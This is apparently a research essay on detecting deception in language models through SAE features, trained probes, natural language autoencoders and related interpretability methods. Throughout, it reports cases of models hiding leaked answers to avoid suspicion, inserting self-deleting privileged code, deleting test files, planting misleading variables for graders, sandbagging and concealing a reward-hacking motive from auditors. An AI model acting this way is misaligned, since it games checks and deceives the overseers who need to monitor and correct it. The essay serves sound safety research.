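In one session, the model was instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. Features for cheating and for having privileged information then became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. No such feature was active when the model wrote the search, which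 suggests that the leak was an accident.

That change within a single session is stronger evidence than a list of active features would be, because the task and the model stayed the same. But the model was also reasoning openly about how to avoid looking suspicious, so the features could have been tracking its words.

The other case is less open to this objection. The model lacked permission to edit files it needed to change, so it found a way to insert code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges. It designed the code to disable itself after running and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the code, and a feature for strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up. The comment gave an innocent reason, so the features weren't simply reflecting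 its wording, although the model had earlier called its approach "sneaky".

dave-engineer.pages.dev's *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) recounts a related experiment on an earlier Claude model. Anthropic planted fake search results, which the user couldn't see, reporting that the company had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model told the user that interpretability research was making progress. Anthropic's analysis concluded that the model internally treated its omission as a form of concealment or deception. As with the deleted test file, the deception lay in what the model left out.

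However, features with these labels respond to more than deception. In another session, the strategic manipulation feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria for its score. The search may have been improper, but the model wasn't telling anyone anything. The features may respond to wrongdoing in general. That could explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues found so little, since bluffing is a normal part of a party game. Nobody has yet tested this by applying features chosen by Anthropic's method to the game.

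### How Anthropic chose the features

Anthropic's researchers had an automated system build pairs of contrasting texts for each concept on their list, and used the pairs to identify the matching features. This is better than searching auto-labels because it tests what a feature responds to. The researchers then added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. Features picked this way will naturally seem relevant to suspicious transcripts. The card doesn't specify how the researchers picked the features that were active in the cover-ups.

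It also doesn't report how often the concealment features are active on harmless text. The researchers flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. If that set consists of ordinary transcripts, each feature will flag about 1% of harmless transcripts. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a cover-up and a feature flags all of them. In 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 100 cover-ups and 999 harmless transcripts, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. With 50 such features acting independently, about 39% of harmless transcripts would set off at least one.

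To deal with false alarms, the researchers had Claude group and filter the flagged transcripts, and then they read the most worrying ones themselves. This works well for finding cases to investigate, but it means the published examples are ones where the feature and the behaviour agreed. To measure how reliable the features are, the researchers would also have to count the deceptive transcripts that no feature flagged.

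The card's steering experiments suggest another possible explanation for the failures in the party game. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognized the danger and refused. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, and further strengthening led to refusals. DeLeeuw and colleagues set features to their lowest and highest values, so they could have missed an effect that appears only at intermediate values.

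When the model deleted the test file, a feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active, as were others indicating that the action might be harmful. The tool that turns activations into English text produced statements about how a grader would react, at about 10% of the tokens. But the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, and they suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one. An auditor using only the features could therefore see that the model was breaking a rule, but not whose reaction it was considering. The auditor would need to know this to recognise the omission as deception.

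In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no long-horizon strategic deception. The same report describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and among the most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats these abilities as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the negative result is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

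### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

A probe avoids the problem of finding the right feature, because researchers train it on examples of honesty and deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced an influential method in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe and extend. It has four steps:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
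2. Insert it as the model's answer after two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Average the activations over the answer, leaving out its last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the finished statement.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which prompt came first.

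The examples of deception lack most of what deception involves, including a particular target, a purpose, and words the model chose itself. The probe learns the difference between two instructions, which may or may not resemble the difference between an agent that lies and one that doesn't.

Such probes are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities). When they used the same kind of prompts with Gemma 2 9B, the results were much more uneven. The table compares this general probe with the best of 16 probes trained for specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

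| Test set | General probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten test sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, which means the general probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer about software problems on the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the general probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless passages of fiction.

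### What changes a probe's performance

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, training facts, layers and token selection, to find out which choices matter. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and token selection 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote 57 pairs of prompts but compared only three layers in Gemma. Seven of the pairs were controls about behaviour such as joking or protecting privacy. If the comparison included these controls, the share explained by prompts would have been higher, since a probe for jokes should be bad at detecting lies. Still, the result held in both models, and it shows that how a researcher describes deception to the model largely determines what the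 probe detects.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than particular facts. Changing the facts hardly matters, which suggests that the probes aren't tied to a subject such as whales. But the two classes in training differed only in their prompts, so the probes could be detecting that someone has told the model to be deceptive. A model that decides to lie on its own might not be in the same state as one that was told to.

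The single probe that did best on held-out validation examples averaged 0.721 across the ten test sets, only slightly above the general probe's 0.689. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. The probe that did best on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

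A fairer test used artificial data for each of the 16 types, so the matching probe was known in advance. That probe beat the general one in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

The 16 types came from a book published in 1991, and the model doesn't seem to separate them in the same way. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. Fifteen of the probes fell into three groups, and only the probe for counterfeit evidence was separate, so an auditor who looked up all 16 names would be running far fewer than 16 different tests.

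Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested how well a probe trained on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B works in other settings. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on examples from these tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the relevant information. Training on role-play had given the first probe a direction that worked mainly for role-play.

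Written descriptions helped correct this. The researchers found the 100 main directions in which activations varied on the role-play data. A language model described each direction from its strongest and weakest examples and rated how well the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions helped discard directions specific to the role-play data without having to identify any single direction as "deception".

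### Why examples of deception are hard to label

All these scores rely on researchers knowing which responses are deceptive. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often don't know, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

One difficulty is that misleading behaviour can be a reflex or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when threatened without considering what the predator will think. A dog that wants to play outside may whine at the door because whining has worked before, even though its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will believe. To tell a reflex or habit from a strategy, researchers can change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical,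 the whining is probably a habit.

The paper describes a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critical summaries of applicants from other countries, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding its reasons on purpose, or training might have given it a habit of criticising some applicants. The summaries would look the same either way. Smith and his colleagues expect the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but they would want experiments to confirm it.

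Role-play causes a different problem, because an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. In MASK, a benchmark that supplied five of Natarajan and colleagues' ten test sets, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, its most common answers included AI safety researcher. The same ambiguity between acting and deceiving affects the insider-trading tests, where the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and the training prompts for the general probe, which tell the model to pretend.

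A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If Gemini had come to believe the first prompt, its answer was false but sincere, and a deception detector should not have flagged it. A researcher who knew only that Gemini gives its real name elsewhere would have labelled the answer a lie.

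A model can even reveal its own apparent lie. In one case, a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and told it to reply with just one letter. The model often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Since it added this explanation, it was probably not trying to make the user believe the answer.

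These problems weaken the evidence against labelled features as well as the evidence for probes. If the models in the party game represented the lie as part of a performance, a deception feature that stayed inactive might have been correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in that game includes a plan to claim the wrong party and hope that the others believe it. But DeLeeuw and colleagues examined the features of two other models, and even an explicit plan can be part of a game.

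### Ways to get better labels

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers five ways around these problems and finds all of them useful but incomplete:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes to be false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
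| Use the model's written reasoning as the label | An explicit plan to deceive is usually clear | A detector may learn to recognise the written plan and miss deception without one |
| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers control what the model learns | The training may produce a reflex, or fail to change the belief |
| Study models that take actions | Actions can contradict what the model says | Real tasks allow many other explanations |
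| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Testing it requires reliable examples of strategic deception |

One argument for detecting false statements is that a detector of known falsehoods would catch every strategic deception. That holds only if every deception includes a statement the model believes is false. Mythos Preview's report on the five tests may not have included one, in which case a detector that checked each sentence would not have flagged it.

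Studying models that take actions looks the most promising for the coding agent, because researchers can check the command log to see whether it ran the tests. They could collect sessions in which the agent skipped the tests and reported a pass, then rerun each from just before the report with one change. In some reruns, they would tell the agent that the reviewer always repeats the tests. An agent that lies to get its code merged should then lie less often, because the reviewer would no longer believe the claim, while an agent that writes "tests pass" from habit should keep writing it.

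The researchers would also need to check that the agent knew it had skipped the tests, for instance by asking it at the same point to list the commands it had run. An accurate list would be more informative than an inaccurate one, because an agent committed to the lie might answer falsely. Each label would take many reruns, and the result would describe how the agent tends to behave in that situation, leaving some doubt about the original message.

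## Methods that do not start from a list

Examples of deception are hard to label because someone has to establish what the model believed and wanted in each message. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, and newer methods describe an activation in whole sentences. Both can find concepts that no researcher had listed. But the training text, the mathematical form of a feature and the language of the descriptions all limit what these methods can report, and they are most likely to miss roles and attitudes.

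### How an SAE learns features

An SAE reads an activation x, which is a list of D numbers, and turns it into a list z of M feature strengths, where M is usually much larger than D. It then tries to rebuild x from z. Most of the strengths must be zero, on the reasoning that a whole collection of texts covers a great many concepts but any one passage involves only a few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give two common ways to enforce this. The first trains the SAE to minimise

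‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the squared error. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by a chosen weight λ, so every active feature has a cost. The other way is to keep only the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets all the weights (W) and biases (b). ReLU replaces any negative strength with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

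Neither version uses labels, but both favour some descriptions over others. Suppose an activation is (2, 2), and the SAE could use the direction (1, 0) for "agent", (0, 1) for "reviewer" or (0.71, 0.71) for the two together. It can rebuild the activation with a strength of 2 on each of the first two directions, for a total of 4, or equally well with a strength of 2.83 on the third alone. If agents and reviewers nearly always appear together in the training text, the penalty on total strength favours one feature for the pair, which a labeller would probably call "code review".

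### Common concepts come first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked out when an SAE separates such pairs. They assume that a model builds each activation by adding up a few basic features, or atoms, out of a very large number. Under that assumption, they prove that an SAE with m features and a suitable limit on how many are active learns a close match for every atom i that satisfies

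pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of training texts in which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A larger SAE has a smaller T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms, but slowly. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundredth as common as the first, the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of m, and doubling it takes four times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

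The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger one. One of the smaller SAEs had a feature that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, and the largest SAE had separate features for these. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while the overlap for an older method, principal component analysis, never exceeded 15%. The overlap between SAEs supports the theory, but 41% to 74% of their features had no close match when the training text changed.

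The theorem also requires that, for any two atoms, one appears without the other often enough, since no SAE can separate two features that always occur together. This could be a problem in the reviewer example, because people who report a result in ordinary text usually believe it. An SAE trained on such text might learn a single feature for both reporting and believing, and so fail to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Adding transcripts of lying agents to the training text would help only if they were common enough to meet the condition.

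### One activation at a time

Both versions of the SAE score each activation separately and then average the results, so shuffling all the activations from a million documents would not change which SAE is best. The activation at one token carries information about earlier tokens, so a feature can track something that began earlier. But nothing in training encourages the SAE to connect the features active at one token with those active a hundred tokens before.

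Lubana and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) treat the moments in a text as independent and so miss structure that unfolds over time. The objection is serious for agentic models. A repair happens in stages, and an agent's decision to skip the tests might show up only as a pattern across many steps. An SAE could return accurate features for each step but no feature for the whole pattern.

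Another difficulty is that each feature is a single direction with a single strength, so an SAE can record who did what only by learning a separate feature for each pairing of participant and role. Zhang and McCoy's SAEs learned many such features, but from sentences built out of 77 occupations and five verbs. Most pairings would be far rarer in ordinary text, so an SAE would be less likely to learn them.

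### Labels written from examples

After training, a feature is only a direction, and someone has to work out what it means. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe the usual procedure for writing an auto-label:

1. Collect texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not.
2. Ask a language model what the first group has in common.
3. Have a language model mark a further set of texts for that concept, and measure how well the marks agree with the feature's strength.

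The third step catches labels that fit badly, but a label can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature is active when a programmer misleads a reviewer. If the comparison texts are recipes and sports reports, the label "code review" perfectly separates them from the passages that activate the feature. Only passages about honest code reviews would show that the label is too broad.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists the labels of 25 randomly chosen features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Twelve labels begin with "references to" or "terms related to", followed by a subject such as roofs, sports injuries or military campaigns. Others describe code or legal citations. The label closest to an attitude is one for strong emotions and pleas for help. None describes who does what to whom, or distinguishes a belief from a goal. The sample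 is small, but it suggests that a list learned from data can look much like one written by hand.

Some of the loss happens at the labelling step. Grindrod examined SAE features from a tiny one-layer model that were active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. The auto-label for one feature mentioned words for physical actions involving force or effort. The feature's strongest examples included "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod suggests that it tracks verbs that take a body part as a participant. If so, the label gave only a topic and left out the relation between the verb and its participant.

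A labeller could avoid this mistake by looking at the feature's direction instead of its examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the direction to a language model's activations and train the model to explain it. However, their training explanations come from a public collection of auto-labels, which language models wrote from the strongest examples. The researchers filtered out the poor ones, but this would not remove a habit of naming topics. Their score has the same weakness because it measures agreement with these auto-labels, so a disagreement could mean that the new explanation is either worse or better. The best version, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with 56% of a broad sample of high-quality labels.

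### Free text, single words and a stricter grammar

Researchers first tried free-text descriptions on image networks. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit, and reported that the phrases captured relations as well as categories. MILAN works from regions of still images, so it can only describe relations that are visible in a single image. CLIP-Dissect usually returns a single word, which can't specify roles.

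Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, combined an SAE with the same kind of list. They trained the SAE on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They then named each feature with the word, from the 20,000 most common in English, whose CLIP text vector was closest to the feature's direction. The names included "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep". People found the features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, especially where the match with the word was close. The SAE learned its features without a list, but the researchers still used one to name them.

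Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, went in the opposite direction and restricted the labeller's language. Their descriptions are patterns built from a few components:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Any word in a category | "red", "blue" |
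| Context | A pattern within one subject area | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | One pattern followed by another | A political title, then a last name |

Labellers can also list alternatives in a pattern or mark part of it as optional. On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these patterns were about as accurate as free text, much shorter and more consistent. When a language model described the same GPT-2 feature from different samples of examples, it produced identical patterns 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two free-text methods. In a study with 24 AI experts, for 9 of 12 features, people using the patterns predicted what would activate the feature at least as well as people using free text.

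None of the components marks a role or an attitude. A sequence can require "agent", then a form of "deceive", then "reviewer", but this records word order, so it would miss "the reviewer was deceived by the agent", where the roles are the same. The researchers had studied thousands of features and added components until they could describe every feature they examined. Features in these small models may rarely track roles or attitudes, or they may do so in ways that short passages of activating text don't reveal.

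### Known and unknown concepts

Two large evaluations in 2025 made many researchers doubt that SAEs were useful. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model's output include a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

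In *Position*, Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because they rebuild activations imperfectly and lose information that a probe could use. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding which concepts matter when the researcher couldn't have named them beforehand, even if they are ordinary concepts such as surprise. For example, researchers can train an SAE on news headlines, select the features that predict how many readers click, and only then interpret those features. In one comparison, this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

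Under this division, an intention to mislead a reviewer is a known concept, so an auditor would do better to train a probe for it. In the grid experiment, where a useless key attracted GPT-OSS-20B, an auditor who didn't know that keys mattered could have looked for features that predicted the model's detours, and might have found one for keys.

Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does little harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check the concept directly once they know it. They can read the headlines and mark which ones express surprise. The same check is much harder for beliefs and goals, since marking which messages an agent wrote to mislead is the labelling problem that made unsupervised methods attractive.

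### Turning an activation into English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for every activation, whereas an auto-label stays the same wherever the feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, which Anthropic has used to audit its Claude models. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short passage of English.

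An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation h inserted where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, has only the earlier layers of the original model. It reads z without seeing h and produces a rebuilt activation, ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report the result as

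1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means that the descriptions are no more use than the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not learned to read activations in place of words. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while continuing to train the reconstructor on those descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

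This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

An NLA has no fixed list of concepts, but its first training stage uses something like one. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 offered, as inspiration, kinds of feature to consider, including syntax, genre, style, narrative momentum and cause and effect. All of them concern predicting the next words of a text. The suggestions did not include the model's own goals or the roles of participants in an event. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings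 lasted through the second stage. If goals seldom appear in an NLA's output, this training may be part of the reason.

### Invented details

The descriptions often include things that aren't in the text. One description of a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt didn't contain. Another named a particular chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records in general.

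To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original passages. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the passage. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

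The researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes, but themes may not be enough for an auditor who needs to know who deceived whom. In the reviewer example, the description "The reviewer is misleading the agent" would have the right themes but name the wrong culprit. The reconstruction score might not penalise this mistake much, since swapping two participants can change an activation only slightly. The published tests sort false claims by how specific they are and don't count swapped roles separately.

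### Beliefs and purposes in the descriptions

The case studies are better evidence that sentences can express information that single labels leave out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions called the variable a trick to mislead a grader. The model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor the variable's purpose.

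The timing of a description can also help show whether a model planned to deceive. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE-like features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that result.

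In the strongest test, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at one token of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations made it give odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't promote any particular number. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

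The researchers also used NLAs to look for the model's belief that it was being tested. They read the NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and usually fell when they made the test questions more realistic.

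These results show that the measure responds to the right things, but it may count more than a model's belief that it is being tested. The researchers' examples of awareness include a description of a "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. A model could recognise this style without holding that belief, just as a person can recognise an exam question in a newspaper. Even a full-sentence description can therefore have the ambiguity between topic and attitude that affected the "sycophancy" feature.

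A researcher could also train a verbalizer to answer direct questions, such as whether the model believes that someone is testing it. But the researcher must then choose in advance what to look for, as with a list of labels, and the questions can suggest their own answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. An unprompted description is stronger evidence, and it can reveal things that researchers might not think to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

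### An audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to identify the one hidden motive behind them all. The model had been trained on invented research about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and had learned to exploit those errors while hiding that it did so.

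Without access to the target's training data, auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them. In successful runs, the NLA output described a habit as an example of a known reward-model bias, which connected the model's behavior to whose approval it was seeking. An auditor of the coding agent would need the same kind of connection.

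The auditors still failed more than five times out of six, despite two advantages. First, the researchers had placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models, and in a real audit the right layer would be unknown. Second, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information about the same invented research. Its output might sometimes have come from that information rather than from the activation, a risk that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge in general terms.

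NLAs are also impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Coding sessions are often longer than that, so an auditor would have to choose which moments to read and could miss the one where the agent decided to skip its tests.

### Teaching the model a new word

The methods described so far translate a model's concepts into existing English. Hewitt and colleagues argued that some of these concepts need new words, partly because a new word reminds researchers that the model's concept may differ from the human one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to create such words. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and used it in a request appended to 700 questions, which asked for the kind of answer the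 word describes. They then adjusted only the word's vector until the model preferred answers with a chosen property, such as being one sentence long.

Next, they asked the model what the new word meant. To test its replies, they replaced the word in the prompt with the description or a single synonym. The table shows how far each replacement closed the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

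| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined the replies to twelve questions into each description. The descriptions did well on average, although the training had never included a description of any property. But a description can pass this test without being accurate. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, break off sentences and make spelling mistakes. The model gave answers even more wrong than the training examples when it followed this instruction. The description does not mention deliberately stating something false,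 so it would not help an auditor distinguish a lie from a confused answer.

In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter replies. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning. Language models also write auto-labels and NLA descriptions, so an auditor might sometimes misread a word in them that another model would interpret differently.

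New words can cover concepts that English has no convenient name for. Researchers taught Gemma a word for answers that a Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with this word, compared with 28% when it had only examples in its prompt. A prompt could also combine the word with others, for example to request an answer that is both short and probable.

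To teach a model a word for "reports written to get code merged", however, researchers would first have to sort reports by purpose, as they would for a probe. A new word also mainly controls what the model writes and doesn't show whether the model is using the concept in a particular session.

### Back to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues write that SAEs are appealing because their features are easier to describe accurately than the original neurons. But the number of neurons that seem to respond to several concepts depends partly on how researchers count. If a neuron has one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, it counts as mixed when researchers treat it as a single unit, but not when they treat its positive and negative activations separately.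 A neuron could also respond to several concepts across a collection of texts but only one in any given passage.

If most neurons turned out to respond mainly to one thing, auditors could study them directly, without depending on an SAE's training text. Methods such as network dissection would become more useful again. But someone would still have to describe in some language what each neuron responds to, based on examples. They could label a neuron "code review" even if it responds only when someone misleads a reviewer.

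## How to measure what a vocabulary leaves out

Researchers measure what a set of labels leaves out in several ways. Completeness is the share of a model's behaviour that the listed concepts can predict. Control tasks test whether a probe could have learned arbitrary labels just as well. Reconstruction error is the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild. A vocabulary can score well on all three and still lack the concept an auditor most needs.

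### Predicting behaviour from the labels alone

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure completeness by throwing away everything in the activations except how strongly they match each listed concept. They train a small network to turn these concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the model uses the rebuilt activations to make its prediction. The completeness score is

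η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy the model can reach from the concept scores, A_model is its normal accuracy and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve everything the model needs, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

One missing concept can reduce the score to 0. Suppose a model judges whether an agent's report is sincere, meaning that the agent believes what it claims. The agent may claim that a test passed or failed, and may believe either. All four combinations are equally common, and the model always judges correctly. Each claim is sincere half the time, so someone who knows only the claim can judge sincerity correctly only half the time, and η = (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the agent's belief to the list of concepts raises η to 1. Yeh and colleagues give a similar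 example and point out that TCAV could miss such concepts. Here, moving the model's activations towards "claims a pass" makes it rate half the reports as more sincere and half as less sincere, which gives a TCAV score of about 0.5, the value for no effect.

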